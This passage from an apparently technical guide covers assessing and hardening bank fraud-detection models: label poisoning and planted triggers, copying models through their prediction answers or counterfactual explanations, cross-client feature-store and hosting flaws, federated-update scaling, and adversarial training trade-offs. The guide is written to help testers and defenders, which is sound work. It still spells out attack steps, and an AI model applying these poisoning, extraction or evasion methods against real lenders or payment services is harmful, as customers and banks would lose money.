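To test a live context, the assessor should also add a false row to a test copy, make a prediction, delete the row and ask a colleague to explain the decision from the logs. Alparslan recommends logging the context and its origin to make this possible, and also checking for duplicates of each record before classifying it. That check found every poisoned copy in his experiment. It also flagged 2% of ordinary records, which would be 20,000 a day at a bank with a million daily payments, and it would miss a near-copy.

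### Retraining without one source

The bank can also train one model on all its data and another without the rows from one source, such as a supplier, branch or reporting channel. Removing any data changes a model somewhat, so the bank needs a third model trained without a random sample of the same size and class mix. If removing the source's rows changes the results much more than removing the random sample, those rows are worth inspecting.

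The assessor should list the records on which the two models disagree most and look for values those records share. Overall recall is the wrong measure for this comparison because ordinary test frauds don't carry the trigger. Recent live payments are worth including, since an attacker may already be using the trigger. The models may disagree without an attack if an honest supplier provided the only examples of some kind of customer. The comparison could also miss an attack if two suppliers' data contained the same poisoned rows.

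A bank that uses a tabular foundation model can repeat the test often, because it only has to remove the source's rows from the context. If a contractor trained the model, the bank has to train its own on the same data and compare the two. This can reveal a backdoor the contractor put into the code or the finished model. If the contractor also prepared the data, the bank's own model may learn the same trigger, so the comparison needs records from another source.

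## Checking models, features and servers shared between clients

Many shops and smaller banks don't train their own fraud model. They send their payments to a provider that serves many clients, some of which may be dishonest or badly secured. Clients can share four things, and each needs its own check. For example, a provider that keeps its clients' records strictly apart on its servers may still train one model on all the records.

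| What clients share | Attack path | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Someone with one client's access finds weaknesses and uses them at other clients | Build evasions through one test account and submit them through others |
| Training data | One client's wrong labels change the scores at all clients | Poison one client's rows in a copy of the data, then score frauds at the others |
| Feature store, the database that computes and supplies aggregated features | One client's records change another's features | Add records as client A and recompute the features of a payment at client B |
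| Server | A flaw lets one client read or alter another's records, model or predictions | Send marked records from one test account and look for them in another |

### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who can query a shared model may be able to copy it (model extraction) and use the copy as a surrogate. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that extraction could take few queries when a service returned exact probabilities.

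The simplest target is a logistic regression. Its probability p for a record x satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + β,

so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant β. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them. Suppose a model uses only the amount, in hundreds of euros, and whether it is night. It gives 0.076 for €100 by day, 0.119 for €200 by day and 0.378 for €100 at night. The left-hand sides are then −2.5, −2 and −0.5, so the weights are 0.5 and 2 and the constant is −3. The attacker can now calculate the score of any other payment himself.

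Copying a decision tree requires a search instead. Tramèr and colleagues used the exact probability to identify the branch a record had reached, and varied the inputs to find where that probability changed. They copied a credit-scoring tree on the BigML service with 1,150 queries in under 11 minutes. That many queries cost less than $6 at BigML's prices at the time. The researchers had trained the target in their own account, so no real lender's model was copied.

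Returning only the class makes extraction slower but doesn't prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues copied several kinds of model almost exactly this way, using up to 100 times as many queries. Some services also answered queries with missing fields, which made trees easier to copy. *TrEEStealer* (2026) points out that a service can remove this advantage by refusing incomplete queries.

The fingerprint method doesn't work on gradient-boosted trees, whose score is a sum over hundreds of branches. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack that instead uses counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would reverse a decision. The attack has four steps.

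1. The attacker submits the record at the centre of the range of possible inputs, such as a loan of €20,000 for someone earning €50,000.
2. The service rejects it and explains that a loan of €15,000 would have passed.
3. The attacker now knows that the decision changes at €15,000, and divides the range there.
4. He repeats this in each part until the service reports that no change within a part would reverse the decision.

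The finished copy makes the same decision as the original on every possible record. In experiments, the attack copied decision trees with far fewer queries than the 2016 method, and it also copied random forests. But the number of queries can explode. If feature i has sᵢ thresholds, the formula in the paper gives a worst case of

2 · (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1) … (sₘ + 1) − 1

queries. That is 31 for two features with three thresholds each, but about 52 billion for ten features with ten each. Real models usually need far fewer than the worst case, but the forest experiments used a dataset with only five features, so they are weak evidence about a production fraud model. The attack also needs the service to find the nearest reversal within any region the attacker names, which real services rarely do, according to Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*.

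There is less evidence on boosted trees. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, includes one security study in which attackers copied both boosted trees and neural networks better with counterfactuals than with predictions alone.

Withholding explanations may do little to protect a model from being copied. Magara and colleagues examined an existing copying attack that uses LIME, a tool that explains a prediction by dividing each feature into bins and estimating the effect of each bin. Knowing which features mattered most gave the attacker no consistent advantage. Knowing the edges of the bins raised the copy's agreement with the target by up to 41 percentage points, but an attacker with similar data can calculate much the same edges without the explanations, because LIME by default places them at the quartiles of a background dataset.

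Their own attack does so without requesting explanations. It mixes the values of known records to reach new regions, searches between records that received opposite decisions, and then moves random features to the bin edges. On targets with continuous features, its copies agreed with the target 7 percentage points more often than copies made by the original attack, which used explanations. However, the attacker saw probabilities, had data from the same source and knew what type of model to train. The targets were also interpretable classifiers, so a large boosted model could be harder to copy.

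Aggregated features also make attacks harder, because a client can submit only raw payments, whereas the attackers in the experiments on tree models set the model's inputs directly.

### Testing with one client's access

The provider can test how easily a client could extract the model by giving an assessor the same access as an ordinary client. The assessor trains copies on 100, 1,000 and then 10,000 of the model's outputs and records how often each copy agrees with the original. The assessor should measure agreement separately on the payments that the original flags, because a copy that approved every payment would agree with the model in the opening example 99.6% of the time.

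A copy matters to the other clients only if it helps someone get frauds past their classifiers. The assessor should therefore build feasible frauds that evade the copy and submit them through several other test accounts, as in the earlier tests of surrogate transfer.

Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* shows what a client of a large payment processor can see. Stripe's model predicts fraud using data from its whole network of businesses. Clients on certain plans see a score from 0 to 99 for each payment, and by default Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or above. Stripe alters the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure how well its models work. An assessor at a provider that does the same should work with the unaltered scores, or the alterations will look like errors in the assessor's copy of the model.

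Clients don't always get the same decision from a shared model. Stripe also offers larger businesses custom models that use the business's own data, such as a customer's loyalty status. A weakness found through one client may not exist for a client with a custom model, so the test accounts should cover the main configurations.

### What pooling gives the defender

A provider can also spot attacks that no single client would notice. If someone spreads 1,000 trial payments over 50 shops, each shop receives 20, which are easy to miss among 2,000 genuine payments a month. The provider receives all 1,000 and can look for shared cards, devices or patterns of amounts.

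In card testing, criminals make many small charges to find out which stolen cards still work. According to WhiteSight, Stripe's detection of these attacks on its largest users rose from 59% to 97% when the company replaced a set of hand-built models with one model trained on tens of billions of transactions. The figures come from Stripe, and because the model also changed, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from pooling data across clients.

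Pooling also gathers enough labels sooner. Suppose a campaign causes five frauds a day at each of 20 banks, and a model needs 100 labelled examples to recognise it. Reports take 45 days on average, and each outstanding report has the same chance of arriving on any day. One bank alone would have 100 labels after about 50 days, and the pool would have them after about 10. Banks with few or slow reports benefit most, since labels arrive at different speeds from different card issuers, as Dhama describes. If the fraud targets a weakness that only one bank has, the other 19 have no useful labels to contribute.

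### Wrong labels in a common training set

The same sharing can spread wrong labels. Stripe asks its clients to report payments they believe are fraudulent, and its models learn from those reports. This helps honest clients, but a dishonest client of any provider that learns this way could report genuine payments as fraud or leave fraudulent ones unreported.

Some banks are testing federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling their records. Each bank trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a coordinator, which averages them and sends the result back for another round. Swift, the messaging network for international bank payments, ran a trial with ANZ, BNY and other banks. Finextra reported that the model, trained on ten million artificial transactions, was twice as effective at finding known frauds as one trained on a single bank's data.

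In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), a team that includes staff at J.P. Morgan, BNY and the Royal Bank of Canada, simulated five banks with 200,000 artificial payments each. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. Models trained at a single bank averaged 0.643, compared with 0.903 for the federated model and 0.925 for a model trained on all five banks' pooled records.

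Most of the gain was in detecting frauds that were rare or absent in a bank's own data. Banks whose frauds mainly involved unusual locations scored above 0.94 on frauds involving account age and amount, which they had learned about from the other banks. A dishonest bank could spread false patterns in the same way, but the experiment assumed that every bank was honest, so it did not test poisoning.

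A dishonest bank in a federation can poison its own records or tamper with the changes it sends. In the usual method, the coordinator computes

new model = old model + Σ (nₖ / N) · Δₖ,

where Δₖ is the change from bank k, nₖ its number of records and N the total. With five equal banks, each change counts for a fifth. A bank that wants to move the shared model by d can simply send 5d. The coordinator can cap the size of each change at C, which limits one bank to C/5 per round, but over 20 rounds this could still add up to 4C if nothing pushed back. It should also verify each bank's number of records, because a bank that overstates the number gets more weight.

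Privacy measures don't solve this problem. Roth and colleagues tested differential privacy, which limits the influence of each record and adds noise. It lowered F1 from 0.920 to 0.879 at a moderate setting and to 0.791 at a strict one. Each bank applies it during its own training, so a dishonest bank can skip it. They also suggest secure aggregation to deal with dishonest participants, but in its usual form the coordinator learns only the sum of the banks' model changes, which would make a tampered change harder to find.

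To test a federation, the assessor can make one simulated bank dishonest and measure how many frauds the resulting model approves at the other banks. The assessor can also repeat the earlier test of retraining without one source, which is practical here because the federated model settled within three to five rounds. As before, this test can make an honest bank with unusual data look suspicious.

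The risk that one client could poison another's fraud model is inferred from how shared models learn. Stripe's documentation, the study by Roth and colleagues, and the accounts of the Swift trial report no such case.

### Two hundred rows in a pool of two million

If a client has 100,000 rows and 200 of them are poisoned, the poisoned rows are 0.2% of its data. In a pool of 20 such clients, the same 200 rows are 0.01% of 2 million. Whether pooling makes the attack 20 times weaker depends on which honest rows resemble the poisoned ones.

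Suppose the client has 300 payments that resemble the fraud, 100 of them labelled fraud, and the attacker adds 200 frauds labelled legitimate.

| Training data | Labelled fraud before | Labelled fraud after |
|---|---|---|
| One client alone | 100 of 300 (33%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Pool in which all 20 clients have similar payments | 2,000 of 6,000 (33%) | 2,000 of 6,200 (32%) |
| Pool in which only this client has such payments | 100 of 300 (33%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

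The pool dilutes the attack only when other clients contribute honest examples of the same kind, so even a very large pool does not dilute a planted trigger in this way if no honest record contains it.

The overall share can still matter, because a tree model first has to separate these payments from the rest. Training favours the splits that reduce total error the most. Isolating the 200 poisoned rows reduces error by the same amount in the pool as in the client's own data, but competing splits may affect 20 times as many rows. If the number of trees is limited, training may end before any tree isolates the poisoned pattern. A minimum group size has a similar effect if the provider sets it as a share of the data. At 0.1%, the minimum is 100 rows for the client alone but 2,000 for the pool. The local number of rows therefore determines how wrong the model is about a group of payments, while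 the overall share affects whether the model separates that group from the rest. For tabular foundation models, Nassiri and colleagues tested ten poisoned rows only in contexts of 2,000 rows, so their results don't show whether the number or the share matters.

Poisoning a pooled model can gain an attacker more approvals than poisoning one bank's model, even if it raises the approval rate by less. Suppose poisoning one bank's own model raises the rate by 9 percentage points, as in the earlier replay example. An attacker who then tries 1,000 frauds there gets 90 extra approvals. If poisoning the pool raises the rate by only 1 point, but he tries 1,000 frauds at each of the 20 clients, he gets 200. At that volume, poisoning the pool gains him more whenever it raises the rate by more than 9/20 = 0.45 points. But if he has only 1,000 cards in total, a 1-point rise gives him 10 extra approvals,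 and the single bank is the better target.

An assessor should add 20, 200 and 2,000 poisoned rows to one client's data and measure the approval rate at every client, as well as the average across clients. The test should include patterns common to all clients, patterns found at only one, and a trigger found at none.

### Shared features change at once

Poisoning affects a shared model only after retraining, but records in a shared feature store can change another client's next decision. Stripe says a charge is 92% likely to come from a card it has seen before, so a provider of that size can use a lot of history from elsewhere when it checks a payment at a new shop.

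In an invented example, a shared feature store records the share of each device's past payments that were disputed. A thief's device has 2 disputes in 10 payments, or 20%. He makes 40 small purchases at a shop run by an accomplice, and the share falls to 2 in 50, or 4%. Another shop that declines anything above 5% now accepts the device. This works the same day if the feature store counts undisputed payments as good immediately, but takes longer if it waits for the labels to mature.

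A client intent on sabotage could instead make legitimate customers look suspicious. If it falsely reported fraud from an internet address that hundreds of office workers share, other shops might start declining those workers' payments. Honest mistakes also do damage. If a client starts sending amounts in cents, the shared feature store records a €180 payment as €18,000. A customer with nine other payments averaging €60 then has an average of €1,854, so a theft of €900 looks small.

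To check whether one client's records can affect another client's scores, the assessor scores a fixed set of payments at client B, adds records as client A, recomputes B's features and scores the payments again. Any feature that changes is one through which A's records can affect B's scores. The assessor can also take 1,000 recent payments at B and rescore them with the records of one other client removed at a time. If removing a client's records changes a decision, the provider should find out whether one client ought to have that much influence. A count of the clients that have had a good experience with a device is harder to manipulate than a count of payments, unless the attacker controls several clients.

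### Servers that run several clients' models

A flaw in a shared server can make evasion and poisoning unnecessary, because the attacker may be able to change the answer directly.

Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, describes a fault on Cloudflare's hosting service Workers AI between 27 August and 9 September 2026, in which 155 answers from a language model contained text from other customers' requests. All 155 were answers to extremely long prompts, which Cloudflare had expected its serving software to reject. The server reused memory without clearing it. Tree models don't use that type of memory, but other software that reuses memory between clients could have a similar fault.

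*MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers were using a critical flaw in MLflow, a tool for tracking and storing models, to steal credentials. Stolen credentials could give an attacker access to a company's models and data, though the report doesn't describe one client attacking another.

The other evidence comes from researchers who demonstrated flaws and reported them to the companies. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a test on Replicate, a hosting platform, in which the researchers targeted a second account of their own. They read the input and output of a prediction and showed that they could alter the output. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024, and Replicate fixed it. No customer data was compromised. At Hugging Face, another host, Wiz found that a malicious model could have given an attacker access to other customers'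 models. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* (2025) describes flaws in widely used serving software that could have let an attacker steal models or manipulate their outputs.

Google's Vertex AI platform has had several flaws that could expose customers' models or accounts. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw that let an outsider replace a model while a customer was uploading it. In the researchers' test environment, the replacement could read other models in the same Google-managed project. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack worked only if the customer relied on the default storage setting and the default storage didn't exist yet. Google completed its fixes in April 2026. Unit 42 had earlier found flaws that could have let a malicious model copy an organisation's other models. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover*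 describes a way to take over another user's account with minimal interaction.

These reports cover AI hosting in general, so the consequences for fraud models are an inference. Stealing a model would give an outsider white-box access to it. A replacement model could contain a backdoor that scanning the training data would not find. Hardware protection may not keep a model secret. *TrEEStealer* describes an attack that steals decision trees from an enclave, a protected area of a processor, by observing side effects of the computation.

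The provider can run four checks without exploiting any flaw.

1. **Marked records.** Send records with unique values from one test account, then search the answers, logs and error messages of a second account for them. Include oversized and malformed records, since the Cloudflare fault appeared only with unusual inputs.
2. **Model fingerprint.** Calculate a cryptographic hash of the approved model file, which changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of the file the server loads.
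3. **Fixed records.** Score the same 1,000 records every day with their features held constant. Any unexplained change in a score means that something has changed in the model or the server.
4. **Recomputation.** Score live payments again on a separate machine, using the logged features, and compare the results.

The fourth check can find an attacker who alters only the predictions for his own payments, which checking the fixed records would miss. If he alters 10 of a million daily predictions, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including one. Recomputing the prediction for every payment would find all 10 the same day, without waiting for anyone to report a fraud, provided he hasn't also altered the logged features.

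A client usually can't do this itself because it has no copy of the provider's model. It can ask the provider for the results of all four checks and for permission to run the marked-record test from two of its own accounts.

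## Making the model harder to evade, and the price

Once the tests have found records that get past the model, the obvious next step is adversarial training, which adds such records to the training data with their correct labels. The resulting model usually catches more attacks, but it may catch less ordinary fraud or flag more honest customers.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on records as they arrived. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest loss after the attacker has done his best, which makes it a min-max problem:

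min over θ of the average of [ max over r′ in A(r) of L(h(φ(r′)), y) ].

Here r is a raw record, A(r) is the set of records the attacker could feasibly submit instead, φ is the bank's code for computing features, h is the model with parameters θ, and y is the true class. The inner maximization searches for an evasion, and the outer minimization trains the model. The two have to alternate because a record that evades the current model may not evade the retrained one.

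Methods from image research leave out φ and alter the model's inputs directly. As in the evasion tests, this can produce rows that no real payment would generate, so the model may learn to resist attacks that can't happen.

Paladini and colleagues tried this kind of training on their neural network, using the one-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Average theft rose by 13% when the attacker knew nothing about the model, but fell by 4% when he knew part of it and by 6% when he knew all of it. Each setting was simulated only three times, so these changes could easily be noise.

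### Feedzai's attack propagation

In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), Melo, Bravo and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, put φ inside the training loop. After training a boosted-tree model normally, they alter the raw fields of some frauds, update the aggregated features to match, add the altered frauds to the training data and continue training. They repeat these steps until performance on attacked validation data stops improving.

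Updating a card's totals after a change of amount takes only simple arithmetic. Moving a payment to another time affects every window, and recomputing them all would be too slow, so the method estimates the new values. For a busy shop, it looks up the average for the new hour, and for a single card, it uses a regression model. The researchers dropped the features they couldn't estimate well, which made no significant difference to the original model.

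The attacker has a budget of up to 100 points, based on interviews with fraud experts. Hiding his network uses 3 points, faking his location 4, shifting the time up to 18, changing the amount up to 26, and switching to a completely different card 49. The search tries many values for every field and makes whichever change lowers the model's score most.

The team tested the method on about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. They measured the area under the ROC curve only up to the point where the model flags 1% of legitimate payments. Moderate attacks cut the original model's score by about 30%, and very aggressive ones reduced it to the level of random guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but lowered performance by 4% to 7% when there was no attack.

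Because the measure only covers false alarms on up to 1% of legitimate payments, a bank that keeps its false alarms at that level would miss more fraud with the defence. The original model caught 58% of frauds at that false-alarm rate. If recall fell by the same 4% to 7%, the bank would miss another 280 to 490 frauds per million online payments. The loss in one milder setting had been only about 1% on the validation data, so a bank should measure the loss on payments made after those it used for tuning.

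The method alters one payment at a time. It doesn't simulate a thief who makes several small purchases to build a history that looks legitimate, or one who poisons the labels.

### Turning genuine transfers into training frauds

Paladini and colleagues designed their own countermeasure to the attack on the Italian bank's transfers. It works with any type of model and has four steps, which the bank repeats each time it retrains the model.

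1. **Train a first model.** The bank trains as usual, including any artificial frauds from earlier rounds.
2. **Alter genuine transfers.** It picks transfers at random and keeps the amount and time, but changes the receiving account, the connection and the other details that a thief can't easily match to the victim's. In one example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account becomes a €3,100 transfer at the same moment to a Spanish account, through a different internet provider.
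3. **Keep the ones that fool the model.** The bank computes the aggregated features and scores each altered transfer. It discards those the model flags, labels the rest as fraud, and puts them in the training data in place of the originals.
4. **Train again.** The model trained on this data goes into service.

The table shows the average change in theft across the three attack strategies, with fortnightly retraining.

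| Detector | No knowledge | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −99% | −100% | −76% |
| Random forest | −93% | −83% | −70% |
| Support vector machine | −91% | −86% | −73% |
| Logistic regression | −75% | −72% | −56% |
| Neural network | −57% | −65% | −35% |
| Random forest plus anomaly detector | −6% | −56% | −24% |

The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 31.89% as the smallest reduction in theft for attackers with limited knowledge, but the results table shows it as an increase. Against the random forest with an anomaly detector, which the paper calls the active-learning detector, a conservative attacker with no inside knowledge stole €46,622 before the defence and €61,491 after it. About 34 frauds got through instead of 80, but the average amount tripled. With only 30 victims in each simulation, a few wealthy ones could explain the difference. But weekly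 retraining produced increases in theft of up to 38.70% for the same detector, so a bank with a similar system shouldn't assume that the defence helps.

Against the other detectors, most of the benefit came from stopping the first theft from each victim. An attacker who got one transfer through could still increase the amounts afterwards. The attacker with full knowledge stole less, but the bank still never caught him.

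The artificial frauds also cover only cases where thieves log in from their own devices. Frauds committed by malware that hijacks a victim's session look different, because they use the victim's usual connection. The defenders knew how the simulated attacker worked, and its strategy didn't change in response to the defence.

False positives rose by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the model. Paladini and colleagues don't say which model had which increase, but they ruled out any setting that more than doubled false positives. The extra alarms probably fall on customers who send an ordinary amount to a new account through an unfamiliar connection, because the artificial frauds look like this. An example is someone paying a deposit on a holiday flat over hotel wifi.

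### Are the extra false alarms worth it?

A bank can compare the costs of false alarms and fraud by expressing both in euros. Suppose a false alarm costs €10 in staff time and lost business, and the bank bears the full loss from every theft. The two months of test data contain about 168,400 legitimate transfers, and XGBoost wrongly flagged 5.03% of them, or about 8,470. A 13.37% rise in false alarms would add 1,130 and cost about €11,000, while an 82.72% rise would add 7,010 and cost about €70,000.

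The table shows the same calculation for four detectors, using the full range of false-positive increases for each. The calculation assumes that someone with no inside knowledge carries out one attack on 30 victims during the two months.

| Detector | Theft prevented | Cost of extra false alarms | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | €185,000 | €11,000–70,000 | Gain of €115,000–174,000 |
| Neural network | €153,000 | €10,000–64,000 | Gain of €89,000–143,000 |
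| Random forest | €51,000 | €16,000–101,000 | Between a gain of €35,000 and a loss of €50,000 |
| Random forest plus anomaly detector | €3,000 | €21,000–130,000 | Loss of €18,000–127,000 |

The defence cut the amount stolen through fraud that the random forest missed by 93%, but it may still lose the bank money, because little was stolen this way before the defence and the random forest already raised many false alarms. The percentage reduction in theft is therefore a poor basis for choosing a defence.

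The result also depends on how often attacks happen, because false alarms cost money every month but the defence prevents theft only when someone attacks. With XGBoost and the larger increase in false alarms, the defence breaks even at one such attack every five months. The experiment probably overstates the thefts too, since its victims never complain. If complaints halved the theft, the defence with XGBoost would still save at least €22,000 more than it cost, given one attack in two months.

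### FraudBench's comparison of defences

Zeng and colleagues compared three defences on the same four datasets. The table gives PR-AUC under attack. On the three datasets with feasibility rules, the attack changed only the fields an attacker could control, and the modified inputs satisfied the rules.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
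| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club, loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov, simulated payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Zeng and colleagues tested adversarial training only on the neural network, where it helped on all three datasets with rules. On Lending Club it brought PR-AUC under attack to 0.316, slightly above the undefended network's 0.308 without an attack. The defence may have improved the model in general, or only its resistance to CAPGD, the attack used in both training and testing. A longer search with a different attack would help distinguish these explanations.

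Clipping pulls any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. It could hardly have stopped this attack, which moved each number by at most 0.1 standard deviations. Clipping removes the difference between a large payment and an enormous one, which is probably why it made the network worse on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. At most, it would stop an attacker who submits extreme values.

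The ensemble averages the fraud probabilities of a logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network. It did well on CCFD, but that test set has only about ten frauds. On IEEE-CIS it ranked payments slightly worse than chance. Averaging may not help when the same record evades several of the models, as often happened in the transfer tests.

Zeng and colleagues don't report how the defended models performed on unattacked records, so their table doesn't show how the defence affected honest customers. Adversarial training can severely reduce performance on such records. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two neural networks on Lending Club. Under CAA, the combined gradient and evolutionary attack, one network caught none of the bad loans before adversarial training and 63.0% afterwards. The other, TabNet, caught 67.5%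 of bad loans without an attack before adversarial training. Afterwards it caught none, with or without an attack.

### Trees that allow for the attack

Before hardening a tree model, the bank should check whether the model needs it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) found that in network intrusion detection, a random forest and XGBoost still detected more than 99% of altered attack traffic. An exact search confirmed that the trees were robust within the limits of the test. But on Lending Club, Djilani and colleagues found that the CAA attack cut the share of bad loans XGBoost caught from 67.9% to 10.3%.

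The simplest way to make tree-based models harder to evade is to add attack examples to the training data, using a search that needs no gradients. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) used Square Attack to create altered copies equal to a quarter of the training set. This raised XGBoost's robustness score on phishing data from 0.372 to 0.755, close to the 0.769 of a random forest. The paper recommends smaller alterations for models that are already robust.

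Robust tree training instead changes the rule for choosing splits. Ordinary training picks the split that best separates the classes, while robust training picks the one that would best separate them after an attacker had moved every record he could across the threshold.

For example, take 100 frauds and 100 legitimate payments. A rule that flags payments above €150 catches 90 frauds and flags 10 legitimate payments, for 20 errors. A rule that flags a card's first payment to a shop catches 70 frauds and flags 15 legitimate payments, for 45 errors. Ordinary training chooses the first rule. But if 60 of the 90 frauds are for less than €160 and the thief will lower a payment by up to €10, that rule catches only 30 frauds and makes 80 errors. Robust training therefore chooses the second rule. When nobody attacks, the bank then misses 20 more frauds and flags 5 more legitimate payments than it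 would with the first rule. The second rule also does nothing against malware on the cardholder's phone, which may show the thief where the victim usually shops.

Researchers have developed several ways to train robust decision trees, some with provable guarantees, and *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) examines how long the training takes. Computing time matters more when a bank retrains often. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studied neural malware detectors that update regularly and found that one form of adversarial training made each update take 3.2 times as long. Stronger versions also missed more ordinary malware.

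### Limiting which changes can help

A monotonic constraint forces the score to move in only one direction as a feature rises. XGBoost and LightGBM both offer this as a training setting. If the fraud score can never fall as the amount rises, a thief whose €180 payment is blocked can't get through by raising the amount to €400. He can still try a smaller amount, but then he steals less.

The constraint applies to each model input separately, but a single payment changes several inputs. Forcing the score to rise with a device's share of disputed payments wouldn't stop the thief in the shared feature store example, because his small purchases lower that share. They don't lower the number of disputes, so the number would be a safer feature to constrain. The bank should therefore check that all the features affected by a change in the raw data push the score in the same direction.

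A monotonic constraint prevents a model from learning real patterns that change direction. Card testers make tiny payments and thieves make large ones, so the riskiest amounts may be at both ends. A model whose score can only rise with the amount has to treat a €1 payment as no riskier than a €40 one, unless another feature distinguishes them. If the bank lowers its threshold to catch the testers, it also flags more ordinary shoppers.

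A bank can go further and rely mainly on fields the attacker can't change. Relying on such fields seems to be why the IEEE-CIS model held up when Zeng and colleagues restricted the attacker to realistic fields. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) imposed a similar limit on attacks against models for peer-to-peer loans. Those attacks reduced a logistic regression's area under the ROC curve from 0.904 to 0.862 and the number of predicted defaults by about 7%.

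This defence disadvantages customers with little history. A student with a new account or someone who has just moved to the country has few records that count in their favour, and the model now gives less weight to their current payment or application. Attackers who take over a well-established account benefit from its good history, and an insider who can edit the protected fields can bypass the defence entirely. To measure the disadvantage to new customers, the bank can train a second model without the fields the attacker controls and compare false alarms for new and established customers.

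### Defending a foundation model through its context

Djilani and colleagues also defended two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, by changing the example rows the models read as context instead of the models' parameters. They divide the context into five parts and attack the rows in one part while the model reads the other four. They then replace the original rows with the altered ones, keeping the correct labels, and move on to the next part. The process runs for up to 20 rounds, and each new attack starts from the original row so that the changes don't build up.

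On Lending Club, the share of bad loans that TabPFNv2 caught under CAA rose from 9.0% to 41.2%. Adjusting the model's parameters instead raised it only to 12.0%. Without an attack, TabPFNv2 caught about as many bad loans as before, and the share of its flags that were correct fell only from 33.9% to 33.4%. However, the best adversarially trained ordinary network caught 69.9% of bad loans under the same attack.

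The strength of the training attack mattered a lot. When the researchers built the context with CAPGD, a faster but weaker attack than CAA, TabPFNv2 caught 42.0% of bad loans when tested against CAPGD but only 14.7% against CAA. A bank that trained and tested with only CAPGD would think its model was almost three times as good at catching evasive borrowers as it was.

This defence assumes that nobody has tampered with the context, so it has not been tested against the poisoning attacks of Nassiri and colleagues. If the bank refreshes its context daily, it also has to generate new altered rows every day.

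### Changing the model before attackers learn it

An attacker who learns by trial and error needs the model to stay the same for a while. In *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments*, Mead, Lewris and colleagues simulated a fraudster who pays $50 for each stolen card and chooses between small purchases worth $5 and large ones worth $50. He learns across 200 cards which sequence of purchases earns the most before the bank shuts the card off. The bank randomly changes its decision threshold at regular intervals.

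When the threshold never changed, the fraudster soon found the best strategy. Changing it every 64 cards reduced the share of the possible profit he captured, and changing it every 32 or 16 reduced it further. Changing it more often than every 16 cards added little. That interval probably doesn't apply to a real bank, because the simulated model had only three inputs and barely separated fraud from legitimate payments. FRAUD-RLA, which had many more choices to explore, often needed hundreds of payments to learn, so less frequent changes might be enough against it.

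Mead and colleagues didn't measure the effect on honest customers. If the bank has chosen the threshold that best balances its costs, any other threshold is worse on ordinary payments. A lower one declines more honest customers, and a higher one lets more fraud through. The bank may also approve a purchase on Monday and decline a similar one from the same customer on Tuesday.

Moving the threshold affects only payments with scores near it. If the bank varies it between 0.75 and 0.85, the stolen-card purchase that scored 0.31 still gets through every time. A patient fraudster can learn to stay below 0.75, and one who copies the cardholder's habits may do so without knowing the threshold. Mead and colleagues suggest switching between different types of model, which would change the scores. The bank would then have to run its evasion tests on every model in the rotation, because an attacker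 with enough cards can keep using a method that works on only one model.

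## Retraining and monitoring while labels are missing

A bank that discovers a new kind of evasion wants to retrain quickly, but its newest payments have the least reliable labels. Waiting for better labels keeps the old model in use longer, and attacks can change quickly in the meantime. Ceschin and colleagues cite an example from email security, where 68% of the phishing emails that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

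### How long to wait

Suppose fraud reports take 45 days on average, and each outstanding report has the same chance of arriving on any day. Then t days after payment, a share e^(−t/45) of the frauds that will eventually be reported still look legitimate. The table gives this share for the newest payments in the training data and its average over a 180-day training set.

| Wait before training | Still look legitimate, newest payments | Still look legitimate, average |
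|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% |
| 14 days | 73% | 18% |
| 30 days | 51% | 13% |
| 60 days | 26% | 6% |
| 90 days | 14% | 3% |

No wait corrects the frauds that nobody ever reports, so the true shares are higher.

The averages understate the problem during a new attack, because all of its payments are recent. Suppose an attack began 30 days ago, and 600 fraudulent payments have gone through along with 600 genuine ones that look much the same. Two thirds of the frauds, or 400, will eventually be reported, but only 108 of those reports (27%) have arrived so far. The next model depends on how the bank handles the 1,092 payments that have no report.

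| Treatment of payments without a report | Share labelled fraud | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the whole month | No data | The model learns nothing about the attack |
| Label them legitimate | 108 of 1,200 (9%) | Scores rise, but stay far below a threshold of 0.80 |
| Leave them out, keep the 108 frauds | 108 of 108 (100%) | The model also blocks the genuine customers |
| Know the truth | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | |

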